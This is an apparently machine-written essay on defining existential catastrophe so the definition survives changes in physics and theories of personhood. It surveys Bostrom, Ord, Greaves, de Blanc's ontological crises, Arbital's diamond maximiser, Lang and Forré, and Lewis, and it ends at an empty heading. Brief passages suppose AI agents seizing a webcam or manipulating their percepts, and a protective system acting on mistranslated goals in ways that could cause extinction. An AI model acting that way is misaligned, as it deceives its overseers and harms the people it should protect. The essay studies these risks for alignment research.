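# Defining existential catastrophe so that the definition survives changes in physics and metaphysics

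## How a change of theory can undo a definition of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of the value that its future could have had. Researchers define such events using words like "humanity", "extinction" and "potential". What these words refer to depends on what exists, and scientists and philosophers have changed their account of what exists many times. A definition that made sense under an old theory may pick out no events under its successor, or the wrong ones.

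Existential catastrophe has two standard definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, gave the longer one in 2013. It covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and, where that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom was defining an existential risk, meaning a risk that threatens one of these outcomes; Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rewords this to define the event itself. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord has no separate clause for extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

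Extinction alone would be easier to define, but *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a story to explain why it is too narrow. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades and everyone dies. The worst of the damage came with the regime, after which something would sooner or later have wiped out humanity, but if only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. A definition therefore needs a word for what people lose when they survive without a future worth having, and "potential" is the usual choice.

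### The theories behind the words

Neither Bostrom nor Ord uses "humanity" as a biological term. Greaves points out that if *Homo sapiens* evolved until biologists classed our successors as a different species, nothing bad need have happened. Location does not matter either, since people who had settled other planets before the Earth became uninhabitable would still have a future. Greaves concludes that the best definition based on extinction alone is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This definition does not depend on how biologists classify species, but it does depend on a theory of mind to determine which beings are sentient. For example, theories disagree about whether a computer program that has a dead woman's memories and talks as she did is sentient.

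"Premature" depends on cosmology. Greaves points out that humanity will eventually go extinct, if only because of the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains. An extinction as late as thermodynamics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. "Premature" therefore means something like "earlier than physics requires", and a new physical theory could change that date or remove it. "Permanent" and "potential" also depend on physics, since both concern which futures remain open after an event. "Extinction" depends on what it takes for a person to stop existing, which is a metaphysical question. Only "desirable" belongs mainly to ethics, and even applying that word requires knowing which beings can be well or badly off.

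### Ontology and its revisions

An ontology is a theory's account of what exists and what things consist of. Classical physics has an ontology of particles with definite positions, and quantum field theory has one of fields that fill all space. An ontological revision replaces one ontology with another. An astronomer who learns that a star is farther away than she thought has learned a new fact but has not revised her ontology, because she still believes in the same sorts of things. The evidence is often consistent with several ontologies, and each one that might be true is a candidate ontology.

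The mildest revisions are discoveries that a familiar thing is made of other things. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an artificial agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have written the goal as a utility function *U*, which assigns every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. Because temperature depends on the movement of atoms, the function takes that movement as its input. If the agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not fundamental, its new description of the world may not refer to atoms at all. *U* is defined on states of the old ontology *O*₀, so it gives no value to the states of the new ontology *O*₁ that the agent now uses. De Blanc calls this an "ontological crisis". The agent cannot plan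 until it has worked out what its goal means in the new terms.

A person in the same room would notice no change. She can still tell whether it is warm, and she can read a thermometer. She is using a human-scale description, which is one whose terms people can check without a fundamental theory. The agent has only the definition its programmers wrote in terms of atoms. Working out what the terms of an old goal refer to in a new ontology can be called rebinding. For temperature, the new referent is fairly obvious, because quantum physics has its own account of heat.

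Sometimes a thing that people's goals depend on turns out not to exist. The entry on ontological crises on the online forum LessWrong gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals, which came from the old view of life, now look obsolete or even meaningless. The same could happen to a definition of catastrophe. The founders of a religious order might instruct it to prevent the destruction of souls, and its members might later conclude that there are no souls. Read literally, the instruction would then be impossible to violate, because no soul could be destroyed whatever happened to people. The members may decide that the founders really cared about human lives, character or consciousness. De Blanc's agent could use quantum theory to work out roughly what corresponds to temperature, but nothing in a theory without souls identifies one of these as the soul's replacement.

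Categories can also split. As long as nobody can copy a mind, the same living body, the same memories and the same stream of experience normally go together, so "the same person" can refer to any of them and nobody has to choose. Suppose a machine can scan a man's brain and run a working copy of it on a computer while he goes on living. The copy has the man's memories but not his body. The man and the copy cannot both be the original person, at least if one thing cannot become two. Human-scale description helps less here than it did with temperature, because people could check whether someone was still alive only while body, memories and experience stayed together. Rebinding has too many possible targets in this case, whereas for the soul it had no clear one. Other possible revisions, such as discovering that our world is a simulation or that the universe is infinite, would cause problems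 for other parts of the definition.

### Potential that nothing can destroy

Greaves's paper describes a definition that fails completely because of physics. The definition uses the simplest reading of "potential", which Ord considers in a note. On this reading, humanity's potential at time *t*, *P*(*t*), is the value of the best future in *F*(*t*), the set of futures still possible at *t*. Futures can leave this set but presumably cannot enter it, so potential can fall but never rise. Greaves gives the example of someone who decides not to go to a party and so may permanently lose the chance of a life with the soulmate who was there. An existential catastrophe would be an event that makes *P* drop sharply.

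In quantum physics, however, every future in the set may always remain possible. Even after the last human has died, a random fluctuation could restore humanity "down to the last atom", in Greaves's words. The chance is minute, but this definition doesn't take probabilities into account. Since the best future would remain possible, *P* would not change. Nothing would then count as an existential catastrophe, not even extinction, the clearest example of one.

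Determinism causes the same failure for the opposite reason. Greaves notes, while discussing a definition based on objective chance, that in a deterministic physics the actual future has probability 1 at every moment. A similar problem affects the "best possible future" reading. If only one future is ever possible, humanity's potential is the value of what will in fact happen, which is the same the day before a catastrophe as the day after. The reading therefore works only if physics leaves more than one future possible and also lets events make some futures completely impossible.

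Excluding such remote possibilities requires an appeal to probability, which Greaves finds is the only relevant difference between a live possibility and a bare one. It is then natural to replace "potential" with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves also has an objection to the original reading that doesn't depend on physics. The best future remains possible under a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, yet such a dictatorship seems like just the kind of event the concept should cover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already identified this difficulty, writing that "potential isn't binary".

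So the reading had a fault even without quantum theory. The dictatorship example shows that the definition misses a class of cases, which a reader could discover by thinking about politics. The fluctuation is a broader objection because it makes the definition miss every case, and a reader with a classical picture of the world would have had no reason to suspect this.

### Organisms, minds and computers

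The term "humanity" raises a similar difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), Sauchelli observes that writers on existential risk seldom say what they mean by "humanity" or "us". Philosophers have rival theories of what we are, and Sauchelli argues that which events would count as our extinction depends on the theory.

According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism and ends when it does. The organism constantly replaces its matter, but on the account that Sauchelli adopts from the philosophy of biology, it persists as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough. The main alternative is the psychological approach, on which we are minds or selves. Its supporters imagine a surgeon moving a woman's brain into another body. If her mind went with it, many people would say that she had changed bodies. Supporters also argue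 that when machines keep a patient's body alive after all memory and experience have ceased, the organism still exists but the person does not.

Versions of the psychological approach differ over what a mind needs. On the functional view, a person is a pattern of mental states, and that pattern could continue in a computer. On the biological view of mind, consciousness needs living tissue, so a computer copy of a person would not be conscious. Sauchelli leans towards the biological view and is "not yet convinced" that the laws of nature permit the relevant kind of consciousness in digital form, but does not argue for any of the theories.

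In the case that separates animalism from the other theories, the environment deteriorates suddenly, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts. Eventually nothing organic remains except the nervous system, or the upper part of the brain. Their memories and plans continue, and they may later decide to return to bodies like ours. An animalist must say that humanity went extinct, because the break in biological organisation was too great for the same organisms to survive it. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would say that humanity survived. The functional and biological views of mind are both compatible with that answer, since living brain tissue remains.

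The reverse conflict is also possible. If continuity of memory is essential to us, an event that broke the causal chains behind everyone's memories would end us all, even if every human body stayed healthy. Animalism implies that we would survive the event, though terribly injured.

A wider definition of "humanity" can accommodate a change in the theory of species, but not a change in the theory of persons. Sauchelli considers a property *H*, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other organism related to *Homo sapiens* in the right way, by descent and perhaps also by culture. With *H* in the definition, evolution into a new species no longer counts as extinction, which is the result Greaves wanted. An animalist could accept a version of *H*, though Sauchelli doubts that such an open-ended property can be what makes us the things we are. Someone who expects to survive as a computer program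 cannot accept it, because the program would not be an organism.

Sauchelli's argument assumes that "humanity" means "us", and not everyone who uses the standard definitions would grant that. Ord counts any new kind of moral agent that we create as part of humanity, and Greaves considers the loss of value from an impartial point of view. Suppose everyone now alive ceased to exist and conscious, flourishing computer minds took our place. From the impartial standpoint, this need not be an existential catastrophe, even if animalism is true and none of us is among those minds. The dispute between animalists and their opponents therefore matters much less from that standpoint. The dispute between the functional and biological views still matters just as much, because if computer minds have no experience, nobody would be left to flourish.

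### When the definition becomes an instruction

These problems matter in practice because institutions may have to act on a definition of existential catastrophe. Ord wants humanity to set up institutions that would protect it from every such catastrophe for as long as it lasts. They could not rely on trial and error, because an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. An instruction to an institution or an AI system to prevent existential catastrophe may be called a protective goal. Ord estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Quantum mechanics is about a century old, and nobody can expect today's physics, let alone today's philosophy of mind, to last as long as a protective goal would have to.

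People in an institution can argue about its founding documents, as courts do about old constitutions. De Blanc is concerned with an artificial agent, whose goal may be only a formula. De Blanc argues that an agent forbidden to change its ontology would not be very powerful, and a protector that could not learn new physics would be a poor one. Programmers cannot rely on rewriting the goal each time the agent's ontology changes, because they may not understand an ontology that the agent has learned from experience. De Blanc also considers tying the goal to percepts, the raw inputs that an agent receives through its sensors, which stay the same when theories change. But percepts are only a proxy for the things people care about, and the agent might manipulate them. De Blanc instead proposes a mathematical translation between ontologies and tries it out on a very small model.

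The LessWrong entry adds that a change of ontology could go unnoticed until something went wrong, and that in the worst case a powerful agent would keep acting on preferences that no longer fit the new ontology. The entry cites no actual instance, so this is a hypothesis about future systems. The earlier cases show what form the errors could take. A protector that equated potential with the best possible future, and then learned of quantum fluctuations, would conclude that there was nothing to guard against. One that identified humanity with *Homo sapiens* might fight a harmless change in the species. One with a mistaken theory of persons could cause an extinction while trying to prevent one.

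### The pathogen and the computers

For example, suppose a pathogen threatens everyone on Earth, and a protective system has to choose among three responses. It can wait for the outbreak to die down, which carries a 10% risk of extinction. It can move people into sealed shelters, which carries a 6% risk. Or it can upload everyone, moving all minds into computers that the pathogen cannot reach. Uploading carries a 1% risk if the functional view is correct, but if the biological view of mind or animalism is correct, uploading everyone is itself extinction.

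The system's credence, or degree of confidence, is 60% in the functional view, 25% in the biological view of mind and 15% in animalism. These numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Risk of extinction on the functional view (credence 60%) | Risk on the biological view of mind (credence 25%) | Risk on animalism (credence 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shelter | 6% | 6% | 6% |
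| Upload everyone | 1% | Certain extinction | Certain extinction |

The example simplifies by treating animalism and the biological view of mind as alternatives, although a person could believe both that we are organisms and that only organisms are conscious. For the credences to add up to 100%, the 25% has to stand for the view that we are minds and that minds need living tissue, and the 15% for the view that we are organisms, whatever is true of minds. The table also simplifies by following Sauchelli in taking "humanity" to mean us. On the impartial reading, the last entry under animalism would depend on whether the computer minds were conscious.

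More information about the pathogen could change the figures for waiting and sheltering, but it would not settle what uploading does to a person. Carrying out the upload would not settle it either, because if the copying worked as intended, the programs would report that they felt well and remembered their former lives whether or not anyone had survived.

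## Translating the old definition into the new theory

An agent that adopts a new ontology can keep its old goal if it has a map from the new theory to the old one. The map matches each state of the world in the new theory to one or more states in the old theory, and the agent applies its old goal to those. With the right map, a protective goal that mentions human beings would need no rewriting when physics changed, and neither would the definition of existential catastrophe. The approach therefore depends on finding that map.

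### An agent that can conceive only of atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, shows what could go wrong without a map. It imagines an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is defined exactly, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and applying this definition doesn't seem to require a theory of ethics. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so the main remaining difficulty is connecting its goal to its picture of the world.

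The article starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensor readings and rewards. Even if one of these programs predicts a webcam's images perfectly, the programmers have no general way to find diamonds in it, because they don't know how it represents the world. They also can't ask for images of diamonds, since the agent could seize the webcam and show itself pictures. The article therefore restricts the agent to hypotheses in a format that the programmers understand. This version, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. The programmers can calculate how much diamond any such universe contains, so the goal has a definite value in every world the agent can consider.

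Suppose AIXI-atomic runs in our universe and sees the results of quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows for that. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe that it supposes contains this computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would actually do. An agent of the same design that was built to protect humans, and that defined "human being" in terms of classical atoms, would stop protecting the people in front of it and try to protect any humans the outer universe might contain.

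The agent would act the same way if it could conceive of universes made of quarks but assigned them all the same value. In that sense, Arbital's agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons, and would go on wanting diamonds. Arbital calls the task of making an agent do this the "utility rebinding problem". Formally, the task is to replace the old utility function *U*, defined on *O*₀, with a function *U*′ that ranks the states of *O*₁ as the programmers intended. The programmers' intentions do not appear in *U* or in either theory, and on some points they may have had none. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and deciding whether it counts is partly a value judgement.

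The problem could also arise without new physics. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably use several levels of description, representing an aeroplane by its wings for aerodynamics and by its atoms for chemistry. Such an agent could lose track of diamonds by finding a more efficient way to represent them, which would probably happen long before it discovered any new physics. De Blanc's paper contains a candidate formula for rebinding, but only for a small class of models, although the Arbital article says that nobody has one.

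### De Blanc's map between ontologies

De Blanc works with finite-state models, which are very simple ontologies. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes action *x*, the model moves from its current state to a new one with a probability given by the matrix *T*ˣ. It then produces a sensor reading with a probability that depends only on the new state and is given by the matrix *A*. The old and new ontologies must have the same actions and sensor readings, but their hidden states can differ.

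The map *φ* runs from new states to old ones, because *U* accepts only old states. It is stochastic, which means that it answers with probabilities. For a new state *s*, it gives each old state *r* a probability *φ*(*r*|*s*), and these probabilities add up to 1. The translated utility of *s* is then the average

*U*′(*s*) = Σᵣ *φ*(*r*|*s*) *U*(*r*),

which is the composition of *U* with *φ*, written *U*∘*φ*.

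De Blanc sets three requirements for *φ*. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in how their states are labelled, *φ* should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, *φ* should come close to such a matching. Only the third requirement matters much in practice, since an agent would have no need to switch between isomorphic models. De Blanc defends it by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

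To turn these requirements into a calculation, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written *φ*⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each theory simulate the other. If an agent translates a new state into the old theory, uses that theory to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new theory predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two theories should predict similar sensor readings for corresponding states.

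"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If *P* is the true distribution and *Q* the approximation, the divergence is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The divergence is 0 when *Q* equals *P*. If an outcome is certain and *Q* gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit, and if *Q* gives it no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then looks for the *φ* and *φ*⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

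Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

The products read from right to left, so *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ* means translating into the old theory, taking action *x* there and translating back. The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal explanation rather than the printed formula. The printed formula has an extra factor in each term, which would make the matrices in de Blanc's example the wrong sizes to multiply. The utility function does not appear in the total.

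### Four places that turn out to be five

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other places have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

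The program searched by hill-climbing, which means it started from a random guess, made small changes and kept the ones that improved it. The best map from ten runs was as follows.

| Old place | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

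The fifth place corresponds entirely to the old fourth place, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The translation works so well partly because the agent can detect when it is at the right end, and its sensor reading there is the same in both theories.

If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four places, the translation would have been less tidy. The new second place would have a utility of 1 and the new middle place a utility of 0.503. The agent would then value standing in the middle about half as much as achieving its goal, although partial success was never part of the original goal.

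The best map also loses information about the middle place. If the agent starts there and moves right, the new theory predicts with certainty that it will reach the fourth place. Translating into the old theory and back with de Blanc's matrices gives the fourth place a probability of only about 0.36, an error of about 1.5 bits, and makes the fifth place the most likely result, at about 0.50. Translating the middle place itself into the old theory and back returns the agent to the middle with a probability of just 0.276 and to each neighbouring place with a probability of about 0.36, so de Blanc's observation that a round trip nearly recovers the original information does not hold there.

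### Half of a living human being

Suppose the old states were "a living human being" and "no living human being", and the new theory included computer copies of people. A copy would answer questions as a living person does but have no pulse, so the map could split it between the two old states, as it did with the middle place. If the proportions were also the same, the copy would be worth 0.503 of a living human being.

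The 0.503 measures how well an old state stands in for a new one when the agent makes predictions, and the method then uses it as a measure of value. This makes it different from a credence. A system with 60% credence in the functional view thinks there is a fact about whether the copy is the person, and it may change its mind in response to an argument. The corridor agent already knows exactly where it is, and it has no further fact to discover about which of the old places the middle one really was.

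This could decide what the protective system does about the pathogen. Let humanity's survival have a value of 1 and its extinction 0. Sheltering carries a 6% risk of extinction, so its expected value is 0.94. Uploading everyone carries a 1% risk even when the copying works, so its expected value is 0.99*u*, where *u* is the value the map assigns to the copies. If *u* is 0.503, the expected value of uploading is about 0.50, and the system chooses the shelters. It would choose uploading if *u* were above about 0.95.

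The value of *u* would depend partly on the system's instruments. If its sensors recorded only conversation, a copy would produce almost the same readings as a living person, and *u* could be close to 1. Sensors that recorded pulse and body temperature would lower *u*. The choice of instruments would therefore help determine whether the system counted universal uploading as survival or extinction, and this seems to be the wrong kind of reason to count it as either.

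A more precise definition of "human being" would not help much if it relied on the wrong features. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a medical agent that must keep as many people healthy as possible and identifies people by their DNA, body parts and normal temperature range. The definition works until people start replacing limbs and adding computer chips to their brains. A patient with these changes could then be harmed in surgery because they no longer fit the agent's definition of a healthy human.

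### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc" and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. The corridor has at most five states, while any theory of the world that a protective system might use would have vastly more. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change could improve but that may not be the best. This matters little in the corridor, but a protective system that started its search from different random values could end up with a different account of who counts as human, and it could not be sure that it had found the best map.

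In practice, de Blanc would have the programmers specify a family of possible ontologies, so that the software could translate the goal into all of them before anyone turned the agent on. This would avoid a crisis while the agent was running if the true theory belonged to the family, but nobody could guarantee that for a goal meant to last millions of years. De Blanc also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, as they surely would over such a period.

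The formula for *U*′ averages old utilities, so it also cannot give a future a higher value than the best in the old theory or a lower one than the worst. Suppose the old theory says that the heat death limits how long people can flourish, and the new theory removes that limit. The new futures could be far better than any in the old theory, but the map would give them at most the old maximum. Losing them could then count as no loss, even though they might contain most of the value humanity could ever have.

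The method also preserves only predictive structure. *U* plays no part in choosing *φ*, and de Blanc's first requirement makes labels such as "living" and "conscious" irrelevant. If a conscious copy and an unconscious one behaved identically and produced identical sensor readings, the method would have no basis for giving them different values. The functional and biological views of mind disagree about this kind of case, so supporters of the biological view would object, though someone who thinks behaviour settles whether a mind exists may not.

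The third requirement is doubtful too, because two theories can make similar predictions without having similar states, and "natural latents" research is still looking for conditions under which theories must share concepts. Pärnpuu cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity both explain the motion of the planets well but use logically unrelated concepts. Pärnpuu considers such cases the hardest form of the problem. Heat is among the easiest, since a "bridge law" connects it to the motion of molecules. Pain is harder than heat because different patterns of brain activity can produce it, so no single bridge law covers every case.

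In other cases the old theory refers to something that has no counterpart in the new one, like the souls that the religious order was supposed to protect. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI system with the similar goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven, and argues that this goal may turn out to be undefined. De Blanc's method would hide the problem. The probabilities in each column of *φ* have to add up to 1, so every new state corresponds to some mixture of old states, however poor the match. The system would get a definite number for every outcome and might keep pursuing its goal with no sign that anything was wrong. A large remaining divergence could serve as a warning, but de Blanc sets no level at which the system should stop.

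A goal may have no counterpart in the new theory. Pärnpuu's example is an agent instructed to fight disease by eradicating witches, which finds that killing them makes no difference to the level of disease. Nothing in a theory of bacteria and viruses corresponds to a witch, so any translation of the word would be arbitrary. But the agent could still measure disease, and a sensible person with the same instructions would forget about the witches and treat the sick.

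Tegmark considers whether programmers could avoid the problem by defining goals only in terms of physical quantities such as energy or entropy. He argues that only such goals are guaranteed to stay well defined as the agent becomes more intelligent, but that there is no reason to expect any of them to ensure humanity's survival.

Readers made further criticisms in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper. One thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm "seems doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric in that *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) and *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) usually differ. The asymmetry does not favour either theory, because swapping the two ontologies along with the two maps leaves the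 total unchanged. But de Blanc gives no argument that this measure is better than others, and another measure might divide the middle place differently. The first criticism is harder to answer. De Blanc hoped only to "open" the subject, and one small example cannot show that the approach would work for concepts such as "person".

### Later formal work

Researchers have since placed ontological crises in a wider class of problems. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the term "model splintering" for what happens when features or concepts shift as the world changes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum from small changes of environment to ontological revision. He says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension to the new situation and sometimes several. An agent could therefore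 notice that several translations were available and wait for advice, a possibility that de Blanc's single best map hides.

Armstrong's mathematics is more general than de Blanc's but further from an algorithm. *Technical model refinement formalism* aims to describe a move from one imperfect model to another, and represents each model by its features, the environments it applies to and a probability distribution. In slides on a category-theory version, Armstrong lists as a weak point that model transitions are "not so easy to understand".

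Much recent work on learning agents either assumes that this problem doesn't arise or deals with a mild form of it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal study of how an agent should update its causal model of the world, treats utility as one variable in the model and suggests that the agent can always determine its value. That is reasonable for an agent that receives a payoff, but it doesn't help an agent whose goal concerns other people's survival. In robotics, *GIFT* (2026) describes how a reward function learned from human demonstrations may respond unpredictably to states containing objects that were absent from training. Someone still has to extend the goal to states that the demonstrations didn't cover, even though the physics hasn't changed.

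*OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The agent infers what objects a game contains and keeps a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses about them. It treats the goal as one more unknown, so it has no old goal to translate. Rewards in the game can confirm a hypothesis about the goal. No such reward would show a protective system whether an uploaded person had survived, so it would need other evidence of what its designers wanted.

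Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use human judgements as that evidence. Their main concern is how to learn people's values when an AI system's behaviour is too complex for them to evaluate reliably, but the mathematics also applies to translation. They represent a person's ontology as a function *λ*, which takes a course of events *ξ* and gives the strength of each feature that the person cares about. A vector *R* gives the value of each feature, and the total value is

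*G*(*ξ*) = ⟨*λ*(*ξ*), *R*⟩,

the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by their values. The AI system may have a richer ontology *λ̂*. A "linear ontology translation" is a linear map *Ψ* such that *Ψ*(*λ̂*(*ξ*)) = *λ*(*ξ*) for every possible course of events.

Like de Blanc's *φ*, the map *Ψ* runs from the richer description to the human one. If it exists, the system can represent the person's values exactly by assigning the values *Ψ*ᵀ*R* to its own features, where *Ψ*ᵀ is the transpose of *Ψ*. If *Ψ* also translates what the person believes about the evidence, the system's model can represent both the person's values and the feedback that follows from them. The result gives a condition under which translation succeeds, but it does not show that such a map exists between today's concepts and those of a future physics. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build the richer ontology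 from existing AI models, but they do not test it.

Lang and Forré also show when human judgements fail to identify the goal. In one of their examples, a person evaluates four pieces of computer code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator believes that none of them do. The judgements therefore don't show how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities, and are even consistent with a goal that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece in which the evaluator does see a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, if the system knows what the evaluator believes about all five.

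The same algebra applies to a person who might be uploaded. In nearly every case that people have judged so far, a living human body and conscious experience seemed to go together. If they always did, the judgements would fix only the combined value of the two features, so they wouldn't settle the value of a computer copy, which would have at most one of them. People could show how much they value experience without a body by judging an imagined copy that is assumed to be conscious. Lang and Forré's framework allows this because it can include simulated cases designed to find out what people think. The system would still have to find out whether a real copy was conscious.

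## Defining catastrophe by its role or its value

A definition needs translating only if it names something that a new theory might remove or divide, such as an atom or a soul. One way to avoid this is to describe only what a person does, or how much value an event would destroy, and then use each new theory to identify what fits the description.

### Definition by role

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argues that a new scientific theory describes a role for each term it introduces, and that the term refers to whatever fills the role. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates this with a detective who tells people in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. The detective says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room.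 The listeners know only what the detective has told them about X, Y and Z. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Formally, the whole story is one long sentence *T*[*t*], where *t* stands for the new terms. Every other word in it is an "O-term", which means only that the audience already understood it. Replacing *t* with a variable *x* gives *T*[*x*], a description that things may or may not satisfy. The definition is then

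*t* = ι*x* *T*[*x*],

where ι*x* means "the one and only *x* such that". In the detective's case, *x* is a list of three people.

The same method applies to substances. Physiologists who don't know a hormone's composition might define it as the chemical that certain cells secrete and that controls the rate of a certain reaction. If biochemists later find that exactly one compound fits this definition, the hormone is that compound. Lewis stresses that nobody has to assume a separate bridge law, because the identity follows from the old definition and the new chemistry. De Blanc's program had to search for a match between two theories by comparing their predictions, whereas here the old definition determines what would count as a match.

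"Person" could be a term of this kind. A person would be whatever remembers its past, makes plans, suffers when injured, and fits everything else that people ordinarily believe about persons. This definition does not mention atoms, so it would not be affected if physicists replaced atoms with quantum fields in their theories.

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, applies similar reasoning to a much larger revision. He argues that if we had always lived in a computer simulation, we would still have hands and sit on chairs, although these things would ultimately consist of bits. Words such as "water" and "hair" refer to whatever has a certain causal role or appearance, and a sufficiently detailed simulation has the same causal structure as a physical world. Learning that we lived in one would change our view of what chairs are made of, as quantum mechanics did, but would not show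 that chairs don't exist. Chalmers makes an exception for many mental concepts, such as "experience", which we seem to grasp more directly and whose reference is less flexible.

### Roles with no occupant, or with two

Lewis's rule is that a term refers to whatever comes nearest to filling its role, if it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Nothing comes close to filling that role, so Lewis concludes that the word refers to nothing. A term can still refer if its description contains small errors. Suppose a detective says that someone, whom he calls Y, went to the attic at 11:17. If Peacock fits the rest of the story but went at 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but "Y" still refers to Peacock.

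This improves on de Blanc's map, which matches every new state with some mixture of old ones, however bad the fit. By Lewis's rule, the religious order could conclude that "soul" refers to nothing, or that it refers to the human mind, which thinks and chooses as the soul was supposed to but may not survive death. Lewis says that near-fit is hard to analyse, and he gives no measure of how close the fit must be.

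A role can also have two occupants. Lewis imagines that the detective's story turns out to be equally true of Green, White and Scarlet. He would then say that "X", "Y" and "Z" refer to nobody, because none of the roles has a unique occupant. (The philosopher Hartry Field proposes instead that such a term refers partially to each candidate.) Lewis thinks scientists can reasonably hope that their theories won't have this defect, but the hope seems weaker for "person", because the role is filled both by human organisms and by the patterns of mental states that have always accompanied them. If the two fit equally well, "person" refers to nothing by Lewis's rule, and a system designed to protect persons would have nobody to protect if it followed that rule.

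Adding detail to the role could exclude one of the candidates. If persons must have a pulse, for example, organisms fit the role better than patterns do. Lewis points out that a stronger theory is less likely to have two realizations but more likely to have none. "Person" raises a further problem, because whoever decides whether to include the pulse is choosing between animalism and its rivals, a choice the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

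A defender could drop the words "one and only" and count anything that fills the role as a person. The man who had his brain scanned and the copy running on the computer would then both be persons. This suits the impartial standpoint, from which it doesn't matter which of them is the original. Supporters of the biological view of mind would object that a copy could do everything in the description without feeling anything. Adding "and is conscious" to satisfy them would mean that the system again had to identify which things are conscious.

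A role also cannot consist of structure alone. If a description required only a pattern of relations, any large enough collection of things would satisfy it, because one can always define relations that arrange its members in that pattern. Lewis avoids this by giving the O-terms fixed meanings. His definitions can therefore survive a change in what fills a role, but only if the O-terms continue to make sense. For "person", the O-terms would be words like "alive" and "remember", and whether these apply to a computer copy is part of the dispute.

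### Whether to go on caring

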